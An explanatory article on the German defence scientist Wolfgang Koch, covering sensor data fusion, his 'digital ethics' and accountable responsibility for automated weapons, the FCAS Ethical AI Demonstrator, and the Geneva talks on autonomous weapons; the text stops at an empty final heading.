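# Wolfgang Koch of Fraunhofer FKIE on digital ethics and responsible defence AI

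## Who is Wolfgang Koch, and what does sensor fusion have to do with ethics?

Wolfgang Koch (born 1962 in Nuremberg) is a German physicist who works on sensor data fusion, the combining of uncertain reports from several sensors and other sources into one estimate of what is there. He is chief scientist of Fraunhofer FKIE, a defence research institute near Bonn, and teaches computer science at the University of Bonn. Since about 2020 he has also written on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons. He argues that engineers have to design responsibility into such systems, and that armed forces have to train it into the people who use them. He helped found an expert panel to apply this idea to the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a French, German and Spanish programme for a new fighter and its accompanying drones and networks.

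### Career and institute

Koch took his doctorate in theoretical physics at RWTH Aachen in 1990, but he is known for his work on tracking, which means following moving objects through noisy radar data. The IEEE, the international engineers' association, made him a Fellow in 2011 for his work on radar processing and tracking theory, according to the University of Bonn's *Privatdozent Dr. Wolfgang Koch IEEE Fellow 2011*. The IEEE gives that grade to at most one in a thousand voting members each year. His title at Bonn is "apl. Professor", which German universities give to senior academics who teach without holding a chair.

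He has held posts in several of the main organisations in his field. His International Society of Information Fusion (ISIF) profile, *Wolfgang Koch*, lists him as the society's president in 2013, a board member from 2023 to 2025, and chair of its FUSION conference in 2008 and 2016. He was a member-at-large of the IEEE Aerospace and Electronic Systems Society's Board of Governors for the 2020–2022 term, as Fabrizio (2019) announced in *President's Message*. For NATO's research organisation, he has chaired a task group on fusing information from many sources and given several lecture series.

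FKIE grew out of older German defence research institutes and joined the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's large organisation for applied research, in 2009. It develops technology for the Bundeswehr (the German armed forces), civilian security agencies and industry. Its work covers every stage from collecting sensor data, through transmitting and processing it, to displaying it on a commander's screen. Fraunhofer FKIE (2026) gave its staff as approximately 630 in an August job notice. In a June 2026 interview with Jürgen Dickmann for DVN, a car-industry trade publication, Koch put the figure at more than 650, up from around 80 in earlier decades. Part of the recent growth came from a merger with another Fraunhofer institute, INT. Peter Martini and Christoph Igel have led FKIE jointly since August 2026 (Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, *Christoph Igel Joins Fraunhofer FKIE's Institute Management*,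 2026). Koch, as chief scientist, represents its research externally and helps decide which fields it should give up.

So he writes about military AI from inside the field that builds it. In a profile for Hessenmetall, an employers' association, he called FKIE the Bundeswehr's leading scientific partner on all questions of digitalisation. According to an author biography headed *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Koch, Fellow IEEE*, he also coordinates Fraunhofer's defence institutes for the German technology work on FCAS. He told Dickmann that researchers who leave FKIE go mainly to the arms and electronics firms Rheinmetall, Hensoldt and Rohde & Schwarz. When he calls a military technology necessary, he is therefore also describing his institute's business, though this doesn't refute anything he says about ethics.

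### How fusion works

Every animal fuses sensor data when it combines what it sees, hears and remembers, and acts on the result. Koch opens his University of Bonn course, *Introduction to Sensor Data Fusion*, with that comparison. He then defines the technical version as combining incomplete and imperfect but complementary pieces of information to understand what they describe better than any single sensor would allow.

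Koch's July 2021 article *On Digital Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* shows the gain with an hour of data from a long-range radar watching two pairs of fighters practise air combat. Many echoes were false, others were missing, and some merged two aircraft into one. The plot is useless to the eye, but an algorithm called multiple hypothesis tracking recovers the flight paths. It keeps several explanations at once for which echo belongs to which aircraft, and drops those that later echoes make improbable.

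The arithmetic underneath is Bayes' rule. The following example is invented for illustration and is not Koch's. A drone finds a vehicle parked under trees. Earlier intelligence about the area gives a 30% chance that it is an air-defence launcher, so the odds are 3 to 7. The drone's camera software now reports "launcher". How much that report is worth depends on how much more often the software gives it for real launchers than for other vehicles. Suppose it does so for 60% of launchers and 10% of everything else. The ratio of the two, 6, is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is

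new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds rise to 18 to 7, a probability of 72%. Then a radio receiver on another aircraft picks up a signal that is three times as common near launchers as near other vehicles. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 54 to 7, or about 89%.

The second multiplication is valid only if the two reports are independent, meaning that, given what the vehicle really is, an error by the camera does not make an error by the receiver more likely. In a network, this condition can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose that when only the camera has reported, the drone sends its report to the command post and to a second drone, which works it into its own picture and passes that picture on. The command post now has messages from two aircraft. If its software treats them as separate pieces of evidence, it multiplies by 6 twice for the same camera report.

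| Evidence counted | Odds | Probability of a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier intelligence only | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| Camera | 18 to 7 | 72% |
| Camera and radio receiver | 54 to 7 | 89% |
| Camera, counted twice by mistake | 108 to 7 | 94% |

Engineers call this error data incest. The false 94% is higher than the figure that two real sensors produced, although the evidence still supports only 72%. If the mission orders required 90% certainty before an attack, the duplicate message alone would have raised the vehicle's estimate above that threshold. Engineers usually either tag every report with its origin, so that the receiver can discard repeats, or combine estimates with a more cautious rule that allows for overlap but produces a less certain answer.

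The likelihood ratio can be wrong too. If the camera system had been trained in open desert and its true ratio under trees were 2, the same camera and radio reports would justify 72% rather than 89%. Koch raised the general point in *On Ethically Aligned Information Fusion for Defence and Security Systems*, a paper for the 2020 FUSION conference. He asked whether the unavoidable defects in the data match the statistical model that the software assumes, and wrote that a mismatch "easily turns data fusion into confusion".

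Sensor fusion raises ethical questions because someone who fires based on a number needs to know where that number comes from. Koch described the link as the question of "how to decide 'well' according to what is recognized as 'true'". On his account, a situation picture is true when it corresponds to the situation. He thinks it must also include its own gaps, because nobody can act responsibly without knowing the limits of the available knowledge.

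### FCAS, and where the human stands

FCAS would have spread such calculations across a whole air force. France and Germany launched it in February 2019, and Spain joined later. The plan has since lost its joint fighter. As Koch described it, a crewed combat aircraft would fly with remote carriers, uncrewed aircraft that carry sensors or weapons and protect the pilot. A network called the combat cloud would collect and fuse the data and send what mattered to everyone on the mission in real time. It would also connect satellites, early-warning aircraft, tankers and transports. Remote carriers can look where a pilot should not fly, but each added link also creates another way for the same report to reach the same computer twice.

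Debates about such systems usually focus on a person's role between detecting a target and firing on it. With a human in the loop, the machine may search, identify and recommend, but not act until a person approves. A remote carrier that had found the launcher would send its picture and wait. With a human on the loop, the carrier would go ahead by itself while a person supervised and could stop it. How useful that veto is depends on how much time the person has to use it, and speed is one of the main reasons for automating. Some weapons already in service fit neither description once they have left the aircraft. A "fire-and-forget" missile steers itself to the target with its own seeker, and Koch has asked more than once whether armed forces should replace such missiles with weapons that people can control until they take effect.

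The launcher example suggests why Koch finds the two labels too narrow. An operator who approves a strike at "94%" but cannot see that both messages came from one camera is formally in the loop, yet the approval adds very little. In the 2020 paper, Koch preferred to ask whether an identifiable person answers for what the system does. He also allowed that fully automated weapons may be justifiable, "even necessary", in certain well-defined situations. The claim about automated weapons is part of his account of responsibility and is much more contested than anything in the mathematics.

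### From supplying facts to supporting responsible use

Koch begins the 2020 paper by writing that the task of fusion research is to find out what is technically possible, where the limits and development risks lie, and what is really new compared with systems already in service. Fusion researchers, he wrote, do not consider whether anyone should develop a given defence system or what it should be able to do, and they need not judge the ethics of its use. Whoever makes that ethical judgement has to take the technical facts into account.

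He tried this out on two cases close to his department's projects, one of which is the armed drone. In this scenario, a roadside bomb stops a convoy in a town and attackers open fire. Several circling and hovering drones give the forward air controller (the soldier who directs air strikes from the ground) a joint picture of the scene and an estimate of the harm a strike would do to bystanders. Koch argues that armed drones in principle allow much more reliable reconnaissance and control than other weapons, up to the final decision to engage. He thought German arguments about drones were mostly about military force as such, and he placed the drone in a line of distance weapons that runs from the slingshot through the crossbow to the cruise missile.

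The scenario makes the thesis plausible, but it is a sketch, and he offers no data comparing drones with artillery or piloted aircraft. In the 2021 article he repeated the claim without the words "in principle". His historical argument is also open to dispute. A drone can watch one person for hours at no risk to its operator. Critics of drone warfare object that this makes force easier to choose, and better sensors do not remove that objection.

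His other, more original case is helping security staff find a person in a railway station who is carrying material for a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive matter. Gamma detectors can show that a source is close and what it is made of, but not who in a crowd is carrying it. Cameras can follow people, but this puts everyone under surveillance. Koch's group fused the two in a way that kept individuals anonymous, as part of a Franco-German project on the safety of high-speed trains.

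The method treats the people in the crowd as interchangeable. Let x₁ to xₙ be the positions and speeds of n people, and Z the sensor data at one moment. The sensors must be of a kind that cannot tell individuals apart, so that the probability of the data stays the same if any two people swap places:

ℓ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ; Z) = ℓ(x₂, x₁, …, xₙ; Z), and likewise for every other reordering.

Under fairly general assumptions, the same symmetry also holds for everything the system infers from its accumulated data. The system records that somebody is standing at each spot, but not who. It may collect biometric data on a moving person only when it can link the radiation readings firmly enough to that person. Koch called this principle "Indistinguishability of the Uninvolved" and thought authorities could certify that systems comply with it.

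Here privacy, an ethical demand, has become a property of an equation that an inspector can check. This is probably the clearest example in Koch's work of what he means by building values into a design. The guarantee covers only the tracking algorithm, not what the cameras record or who keeps the footage. The mathematics also can't determine how much suspicion justifies identifying someone, which matters because a patient going home from a thyroid scan also gives off gamma radiation.

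Both cases are hard to fit into the division of labour the paper began with. By the end, Koch calls the use of uncontrollable technology "immoral per se" and says that the ethical development of armed drones deserves active encouragement. He also recommends that every digital defence project come with a public analysis of who controls it and who answers for it, partly because it would otherwise be hard to win political approval for such projects. These may be good judgements about what to build and how, but an engineer who makes them is doing more than supplying facts.

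Koch does not claim to be neutral in the 2021 article, which appeared in the magazine of the IEEE society on whose board he then sat. He asked how people who work on fusion can give technical support to the responsible use of the power they are creating, and said that anyone who enters so controversial a subject must admit his basic convictions. His own draw on Aristotle, Christian natural law and the founding ideas of the Bundeswehr, and from them he developed what he calls digital ethics. The magazine received the manuscript on 5 March 2020, and Koch was still checking web references for the conference paper a week later, so the difference between the two texts does not reflect a change of mind. Both address the same problem, but the article sets out his convictions, and it became the basis for his later work.

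Koch uses the term AI broadly throughout this work. He said in 2021 that he deliberately left it imprecisely defined, to cover a wide range of algorithms, including machine learning and Bayesian methods. *Information Fusion for Defence* (Koch, 2024) adopts a definition from the United States, which describes AI as machines performing tasks that normally require human intelligence. This includes "even decades-old AI" such as autopilots and missile guidance. By this definition, the launcher calculation and the tracking of the four fighters are both AI.

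Koch has good reason to use "AI" so broadly, since whoever fires on a false 94% has the same problem whether a neural network or a line of arithmetic produced it. But the term then covers methods that differ greatly in how far anyone can inspect them. A reviewer can check the launcher calculation step by step and find the doubled report, while a large neural network offers no such steps to follow. Koch's statement that armed forces already depend on AI is true of radar tracking, but readers learn little from it about learned models that choose targets. Koch knows the difference well. In 2020 he called neural networks "greedy, brittle, and opaque" and always the second-best solution. By 2026 he was telling Dickmann that data-driven models bring real breakthroughs where physical models reach their limits, such as in chemical sensing, but that expert knowledge already in mathematical form is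 usually better used than learned again from data.

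## What does Koch mean by digital ethics and by human responsibility for weapons?

Koch's digital ethics starts from his view that democracies must be able to fight "at machine speed", because an air force that needs minutes to find targets and assign weapons to them will lose to an opponent whose computers do it within seconds. He isn't addressing pacifists, and in his 2024 essay he took up a remark by Josep Borrell, then the European Union's foreign policy chief, that Europeans had been too Kantian and not Hobbesian enough, meaning that they trusted in law and thought too little about power.

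Technical knowledge produces that power but cannot direct it. In a December 2021 essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, Koch called such knowledge "Baconian", after Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who wanted science to give people command over nature. He described AI-based weapons as "a glaring example of the modern crisis". He wanted to complement Baconian knowledge with ethical knowledge, by which he meant an understanding of what human beings are and what their purpose is.

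Koch holds that only "somebody", never "something", can act on ethical knowledge. The distinction comes from Robert Spaemann (1927–2018), a German Catholic philosopher whose book *Persons* is about it. For Spaemann, adding abilities to an object will never make it a person. A program that flies better than a human pilot is still something, while the pilot is somebody even when asleep. Koch also draws on Kant, who defined a person as a being to whom we can impute actions, and a thing as whatever we cannot hold to account in that way. A missile that causes a death is a thing in this sense, since nobody can put it on trial or expect it to feel remorse.

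Philosophers who think that a computer could in principle have a mind will reject Spaemann's general claim. Koch's argument about the weapons he discusses doesn't depend on all of it, since hardly anyone proposes to hold a targeting program responsible. He concludes that engineering must be "anthropocentric", meaning that a designer starts from the person who has to perceive, decide and act, and works out what help that person needs. In the same essay he supports this with Pope Benedict XVI's speech to the German parliament about an "ecology of man", the idea that people have a nature they did not make and must respect.

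### Ethics, ethos and morality

Koch separates three levels that people tend to confuse in everyday speech. Digital ethics is the theory of right decisions in the use of digital technology. Digital ethos is the attitude of the people who build and use it. Digital morality consists of concrete guidelines. In the case of the suspected launcher, digital ethics covers how far an officer may rely on a computed probability. An officer who habitually asks where the 94% came from, even when tired and under fire, has the right ethos. A rule that nobody may fire until the screen shows the origin of every report would belong to digital morality.

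Koch wants defence scientists to do this work without "moralizing". In 2024 he wrote that the technical competence and "applied morality" that engineers and soldiers need can be taught, and that the questions AI raises for them are more acute than before but "not fundamentally new". He has also suggested an analogy between the soldier's ethos and the Hippocratic Oath.

His model for the ethos is Innere Führung, the leadership philosophy of the German armed forces, which ties obedience to conscience and constitutional values. General Wolf Graf von Baudissin (1907–1993) was its main architect in the 1950s, when West Germany was building a new army after the Nazi dictatorship. Under German law, which still reflects the idea, soldiers need not obey an order that violates human dignity and must not obey one that would make them commit a crime. Baudissin thought that the further a weapon reaches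 and the more it destroys, the more the people behind it need to know what they are doing. Koch applies this to software, arguing that soldiers can hardly exercise their conscience over an attack if they do not understand how the machine arrived at it.

Koch himself sees a weakness in this foundation. He raised it in *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, a 2024 interview in Ethics and Armed Forces with him and Ansgar Rieks, a retired lieutenant general and former deputy chief of the German Air Force. Koch cited the constitutional lawyer Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde's dictum that a free society depends on conditions it cannot itself guarantee. He said that Baudissin and the other founders of Innere Führung were Christians through and through, whereas perhaps half of today's soldiers belong to no church, and he asked, "What will our ethics be?"

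Koch and Matter (2024) go further in *Who Decides What to Do?*. They hold that people can reflect meaningfully on defence decisions only if they have a concept of the human that separates the natural from the artificial and leaves room for freedom. That seems too strong. People of every faith and of none have agreed on the laws of war without first agreeing on free will, and an atheist can learn to distrust a duplicated sensor report as well as a Catholic can. Most of Koch's practical programme would still hold without the metaphysics, though his explanation of why soldiers should care about it would be weaker.

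### Accountable responsibility

Koch divides responsibility into three parts: who bears it, for whom, and before whom. The preamble to the German constitution includes the first and third when it speaks of the German people's responsibility "before God and man". An officer who orders a strike on the launcher is responsible for the aircrews the launcher threatens and for any civilians nearby, and must answer to superiors, conscience and possibly a court.

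None of this requires a person to approve every shot, and Koch disagrees with many critics of autonomous weapons on this point. He would replace a fixed human-in-the-loop rule with the test from his 2020 paper, which he calls accountable responsibility. He has written that fully automated weapons on uncrewed platforms "may well be justifiable" if an identifiable person answers for the system.

In the Ethics and Armed Forces interview, Koch gives the example of a frigate under attack from missiles that skim the surface of the sea. Radar detects them very late, so the defence system evaluates the threat and assigns weapons without human approval. But the commander has to switch the system on first, and won't do so while the ship is visiting Kiel for the sailing regatta. Other people set its parameters earlier, when they planned the mission, developed the programme or did the research. Koch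 concluded that the people who design, build and use the machine are responsible, never the machine itself.

In the frigate example, a rule requiring approval for each shot would forbid a defence that few people object to. Koch's standard also has a problem here, because he asks for an identifiable person and then names at least three groups. After an accident, the commander can point to the settings, the programmer to the specification, and the designer to the commander who switched the system on. For accountable responsibility to mean more than that somebody was involved, a navy would have to write down beforehand who answers for which decision.

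Koch is also uneasy about how far rules should relieve decision-makers of their burden. In the interview he recalled a German law that would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in 2006. Koch saw the law as an attempt to use rules to take the burden off the pilot, and the judgment as a ban on "algorithmization". He contrasted this with the rules for rationing intensive care that Germany adopted after the Covid pandemic, which he also considered an algorithm but which the court had not challenged. His reading of the judgment is debatable, because the judges objected mainly to the state killing innocent passengers, whoever or whatever made the decision. The contrast also no longer holds, because in 2025 the court struck down the rationing rules too, finding that the federal parliament had no power to make them.

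### The responsibility gap

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow had set out the main objection to this position in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined a weapon that selects its own targets and deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the weapon could attack the wrong people, or if it had learned from experience and they could not have predicted its choice. The more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander who sent it out. Blaming the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for such deaths, and concluded that using the weapon would be wrong.

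Koch agrees with him about the machine, but denies that weapons choose anything in the sense the argument requires. He prefers "automation" to "autonomy", and asked his interviewer whether a coffee machine is autonomous because it makes filter coffee without help. He said machines can do only what people can do, but much faster and on a larger scale. If he is right, whoever sets the weapon is responsible for what it does, just as a gunner is responsible for a shell.

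But a gunner knows roughly where the shell will land. Later in the same interview Koch said that AI will always be something of a black box, which explanation techniques can at best turn grey. He compared the soldier using it to a hunter who doesn't know what goes on in his trained dog's soul but knows how to work with the dog. The comparison supports Sparrow's position more than Koch's, because a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that nobody could have foreseen without being guilty of it. Rieks pointed to civil aviation, which tests aircraft until critical failures are extremely unlikely and insures the remaining risk. His model has the same limit, because insurance compensates the victims without settling who, if anyone, did wrong.

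A better defence of Koch's view is that commanders answer for the risks they knowingly take. Suppose trials show that the frigate's system wrongly engages one in 100,000 of the aircraft that come near it (the figure is invented). A commander who knows this, and switches the system on only in waters closed to civil traffic, can justify that decision even if the system mistakenly hits an aircraft nobody chose as a target. But if the sensors meet conditions unlike those in the trials, the error rate may no longer hold. The commander has then accepted a risk of unknown size, and Sparrow's responsibility gap returns. On this reading, Koch's position depends more on testing a weapon and keeping it within the conditions it was tested for than on the philosophy of persons.

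Putting a person back in the loop does not settle the matter either. Rieks described an operator who is blamed whichever way a decision goes wrong, either for trusting the machine when they should have known better or for overruling an excellent system. He wanted the machine to indicate how certain it is and the human to keep the power to override it. An override makes it easier to say who decided, but it can also make the outcome worse. Rieks himself brought up the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, where automatic warning systems would have kept the two aircraft apart if a controller under great pressure had not intervened.

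### How much control did the FCAS panel promise?

In 2020 the FCAS panel promised full human control of the system at all times. This is compatible with Koch's view of automated weapons if control means that a person switches the weapon on, sets its limits and can recall it, but not if a person has to approve each attack. The first meaning, however, allows much more than most citizens would expect from a promise of full control.

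Christoph Marischka, of the German anti-militarist research group Informationsstelle Militarisierung, has criticised the panel's leading figures for defining control broadly and autonomous weapons narrowly. The 2024 interview supports much of his criticism. When the interviewer cited the Red Cross's definition of autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention, Koch replied with the coffee machine example. Rieks offered a "mathematical" definition under which only 100% automation is autonomy and 98% is "highly automated". He could then say that there will never be an autonomous system without human influence, since someone always builds and launches a weapon.

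Diplomats use a different definition. Under the *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, a system counts as one if it can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening in those steps. The group provisionally agreed that it still counts if a person has set the parameters of the target. The frigate's missile defence seems to qualify, at least once it is switched on. Germany used to define the term so narrowly that no weapon qualified. In 2018 it told the Geneva talks that an autonomous weapon must be able to learn and to develop self-awareness.

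Koch can fairly reply that he hides nothing, since he openly defends automated weapons and names the people he would hold responsible. Marischka's criticism therefore weakens the panel's promise more than Koch's own argument. Meaningful human control is the disputed standard that people must have real, not just nominal, control over the use of force. Koch said that people can interpret the term as flexibly as any legal one, and this is also true of accountable responsibility.

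Rieks gave a more concrete answer for FCAS. He said the pilot of the crewed fighter would be the human in the loop and make the final decision, partly because jamming can cut the connection to a distant headquarters. But jamming can also cut the pilot off from a remote carrier, which must then either break off or continue alone, and the promise needs to cover that case. Koch remarked in the same conversation that with drones, and especially swarms, "you have to let the AI off the leash". He was talking about air combat and an unexpected winning move in the board game Go, so he probably meant manoeuvres more than the choice of whom to kill. The two are hard to separate in a dogfight, and Rieks immediately answered that certification would require a limiting box around the AI.

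### Superior technology or a binding ban

The Red Cross, the pope and the UN secretary-general want strict, legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, as Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. The most specific of these proposals come from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which asked in an August 2026 working paper for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives "by nature", such as a tank or a missile launcher, but not a house that becomes a target because soldiers have moved in.

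Koch and the Red Cross agree on more than their vocabulary suggests. The ICRC also supported a draft prohibition on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, and a draft requirement that such systems be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Koch had called the use of uncontrollable technology immoral in 2020, and the doubled camera report is a failure of traceability. They differ over weapons that work as intended:

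| Weapon | Does a person approve each attack? | Accountable responsibility | ICRC proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote carrier that finds a launcher, sends its picture and waits | Yes | Acceptable if the officer can judge the picture | Acceptable |
| Frigate defence against incoming missiles | No | Acceptable | Probably acceptable |
| Drone that attacks any soldier it detects in a marked area | No | Possibly acceptable | Banned |

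Koch's standard has no category for the drone in the last row. Accountable responsibility does not rule it out if an officer has defined the area, knows the error rate and answers for the result. A critic who thinks a machine should never select a human being for death, however accurate it is, will find the standard incomplete.

Koch replies to calls for restraint that anyone who wants to act responsibly needs superior technology, and that those who do without it "forgo the ability to act in an ethically responsible way". Rieks made the military argument that if Germany banned AI and its opponents did not, he would have fulfilled his responsibility completely and would "lose every conflict". He added that better situation pictures and more accurate weapons make it easier to keep to ethical criteria.

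Koch's own account of the war in Ukraine weakens the claim about accuracy. He said he had long believed that modern algorithms would lift the fog of war and allow surgical precision, but the war surprised him because "the transparent battlefield in Ukraine is lethal". Good sensors let an army spare civilians, but they also let it find and kill far more soldiers. Superior technology may be necessary for responsible action in some battles, but it isn't enough, because the outcome depends on the people giving the orders.

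The argument from defeat is stronger, but it applies to a country that disarms alone, and the Red Cross is asking for a treaty that would bind every state that joins. To answer the Red Cross, Koch would have to show that the states that matter would not join or would cheat, and recent diplomacy gives him some support.

### Germany and the Geneva talks

Germany has opposed autonomous weapons in principle for years, but its wording leaves room for systems like FCAS. The coalition that took office in 2021 rejected lethal autonomous weapons "completely" removed from human control. International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. In a working paper, Germany (2024) counted autonomous weapons among the most pressing and complex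 questions in arms control. In September 2025 it was one of 42 states that declared the draft rules ready for negotiation, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law.

In their *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), these states supported a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others. They also noted growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That phrase is much closer to Koch's position than to a fixed human-in-the-loop rule, since the right amount of control may vary with the situation. Germany's diplomats and Koch could both accept the frigate. But the German government has said it is ready to negotiate prohibitions, and Koch's standard does not contain any.

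According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the expert group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The text is non-binding. Shortly before its adoption, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that a majority supported the draft, while the United States and Russia were proposing late changes and deletions. The United States preferred something like guidelines to a treaty, arguing that international humanitarian law already governs the conduct of war.

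The treaty's review conference in November was supposed to decide what would follow. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, Farge reported. The conference ended on 21 November with a pledge to develop new rules within two years, but did not settle whether they will be binding. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026), who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". He also reports that a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed.

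Any member state can block a consensus, so Russia or the United States can also stop a binding text in 2028. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that governments should consider a process outside the convention, where a willing majority could write a treaty without those two countries. Germany would then have to choose between joining rules that Russia rejects and keeping to existing humanitarian law and its own policy, the only current limits on its automated weapons.

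## How would his design principles work inside a weapon system?

An officer can answer for an attack only if the weapon system gives that officer the means to judge it. *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch, 2022) divides the help a machine should give into four kinds. Cognitive assistance fuses incoming data into a picture of the situation. Volitive assistance carries out what people decide, for example by turning an officer's order to search a valley for launchers into flight paths, camera angles and radio links for several drones. Reflective assistance helps users question the picture by showing how reliable and complete it is. Normative assistance compares the possible actions with the rules for the mission.

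Koch added the reflective and normative functions because the other two can fail in ways that an operator won't notice. A broken sensor, a programming error, misused training data or a report counted twice can corrupt the picture. The software may display vehicles that don't exist (artefacts) or miss vehicles that do (blind spots). An enemy may take over a drone and make it send false data or start an action nobody ordered. People may also trust the machine blindly or refuse to use it when they should.

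Koch wants the system to detect and compensate for such failures, which he calls "Artificial Self-criticism". This is easier for some failures than others. Origin tags handle duplicated reports. Software can't list the vehicles it has overlooked, though it can mark the parts of the valley that no sensor has covered. Once an enemy controls a drone, its reports on its own condition can't be trusted, so the check has to come from outside the drone. An operator who trusts the machine too much may also trust its self-criticism too much.

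### What the operator sees

Airbus hired Fraunhofer FKIE and the Munich firm DMI Solutions to build a simulator, the Ethical AI Demonstrator, for trying out these ideas. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *Explainable AI* (2021), the simulator was meant to lay the foundations for certifying FCAS and approving it ethically. Explainable AI is a set of methods for showing what a model's result depends on.

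The panel, which publishes as the FCAS Forum, set out the scenario in its slides *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (October 2021). The mission is to destroy an enemy electricity substation near Affoltern am Albis, a Swiss town south-west of Zurich. Two batteries of SA-22s guard it. The SA-22 is a Russian air-defence system that carries missiles and guns on a heavy truck. Two more batteries are moving in, while military convoys passing through the area distract attention from them. A reconnaissance drone flies ahead of the main force, and its operator must assess as many vehicles as possible before the enemy shoots the drone down. An SA-22 can fire four to six seconds after acquiring a target. Many civilian trucks look similar, and crews can hide the weapons under a tarpaulin.

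The software highlights each suspected SA-22 in the video and shows a vehicle type and a certainty level. The operator then has to confirm or reject the detection, or ask for more investigation. In Koch's design, a dialogue for each object offers three checks:

- A magnified image, with highlighting on the parts of the vehicle that the software recognised.
- A breakdown by sensor, showing which one "tipped the scales" and how confident each type of sensor is. For the launcher under the trees, the operator would see how much of the 89% came from the camera and how much from the radio receiver.
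- A check against the rules of engagement, as far as fixed algorithms can perform it, which the operator then confirms.

Koch calls these dialogues "optional", so an operator in a hurry could confirm a target without opening one.

*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes the simulator as built. The video comes from an Airbus pilot-training simulator, and Airbus's own recognition software searches it for vehicles. The team received that software as a black box, so they used a method called LIME to explain its results from outside. LIME makes many altered copies of an image, records how the software's output changes, and fits a simple model to those changes. This produces a heat map of the areas that most affected the output. The paper describes neither the breakdown by sensor nor the check against the rules. A heat map centred on the radar dish shows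 that the dish influenced the result, but it doesn't show whether the dish is real.

### Which rules can software apply?

Koch based his answer on comments by the lawyer Tassilo Singer. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and Koch thinks software can apply part of this rule by barring automatic attacks unless the probability that the target is a combatant exceeds a set threshold. Geographic limits such as no-fly zones are even easier to code.

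Proportionality is different because it requires a value judgement. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software might estimate how many homes and hospitals would lose power if the substation went down, but no formula determines how many are too many. Koch saw no technical solution for such judgements. The demonstrator doesn't address proportionality, because its operator only has to decide which trucks are SA-22s.

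Even distinction is harder than recognising a truck. The October 2021 minutes (FCAS Forum, 2021) record an answer on this point, which was that the AI only classifies objects and that discriminating between civilian and military targets is more difficult. For an SA-22 the two tasks are nearly the same, because an air-defence launcher is military by nature. But someone carrying a rifle may be a soldier, a hunter or a soldier about to surrender.

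Koch proposed starting with an assistant that checks the simple rules and leaves the complex ones to a person. The system could take over more of the complex rules as operators came to understand and trust it, but their trust would not show that it had learned to weigh lives against military advantage.

By 2024 Koch had gone further, writing that the system must check automatically and instantly which options are lawful, and must inform soldiers whose decision breaks the law or the rules of engagement. If proportionality still can't be coded, passing this check means only that the attack breaks none of the coded rules. An operator who takes a pass to mean that the attack is lawful would be relying on the program for the hardest judgement, proportionality, which it hasn't made.

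### What a threshold permits

Koch himself raised the main objection to thresholds, that such a figure might imply that "attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable". That corresponds to a threshold of 98% if the system is calibrated, meaning that two of every 100 targets it rates at 98% are mistakes. At 87%, a figure from the panel's first slides, 13 are mistakes. Targets rated above the threshold produce fewer errors, so the threshold is the highest risk of error the commander will accept in any one attack, not the average risk. Some of the mistakes may also be other military trucks rather than civilians.

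The October slides show four vehicles marked 83%, 70%, 65% and 62%. These numbers illustrated an early design and are not test results, but they are useful for seeing how a threshold works. If each number is the calibrated probability that the vehicle is an SA-22, then on average 2.8 of the four would be SA-22s.

| Attack at or above | Vehicles attacked | Expected mistakes | Expected SA-22s left |
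|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.17 | 1.97 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 2.80 |

A higher threshold protects truck drivers but leaves more launchers able to fire at aircrews. Whoever sets it weighs one group's lives against another's, and Koch says this kind of judgement cannot be coded. A program can apply the threshold, but a person still has to choose it. Koch notes that military reporting procedures already attach numbers to words, with "likely" covering 30 to 90% and "probable" anything above that. On this scale, none of the vehicles on the panel's slides was a "probable" SA-22.

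All of this assumes calibration, which an enemy has good reason to disrupt. Suppose that in trials the software rated 100 vehicles 87% likely to be launchers, and 87 of them were. If the enemy then puts out 87 decoys that earn the same rating, only 87 of the 187 vehicles are launchers, or 47%, but the screen still shows 87%. Concealment causes the opposite error, because a covered launcher may get a low rating or none. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021) records that participants at the panel's April 2021 meeting said an opponent could pull a coloured tarpaulin over the truck, and that they expected the next generation of vehicles to carry countermeasures against AI. The reply was that engineers were considering adding data from intercepted signals. This would help against a tarpaulin, but less against a decoy with a transmitter.

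### Marischka's criticism

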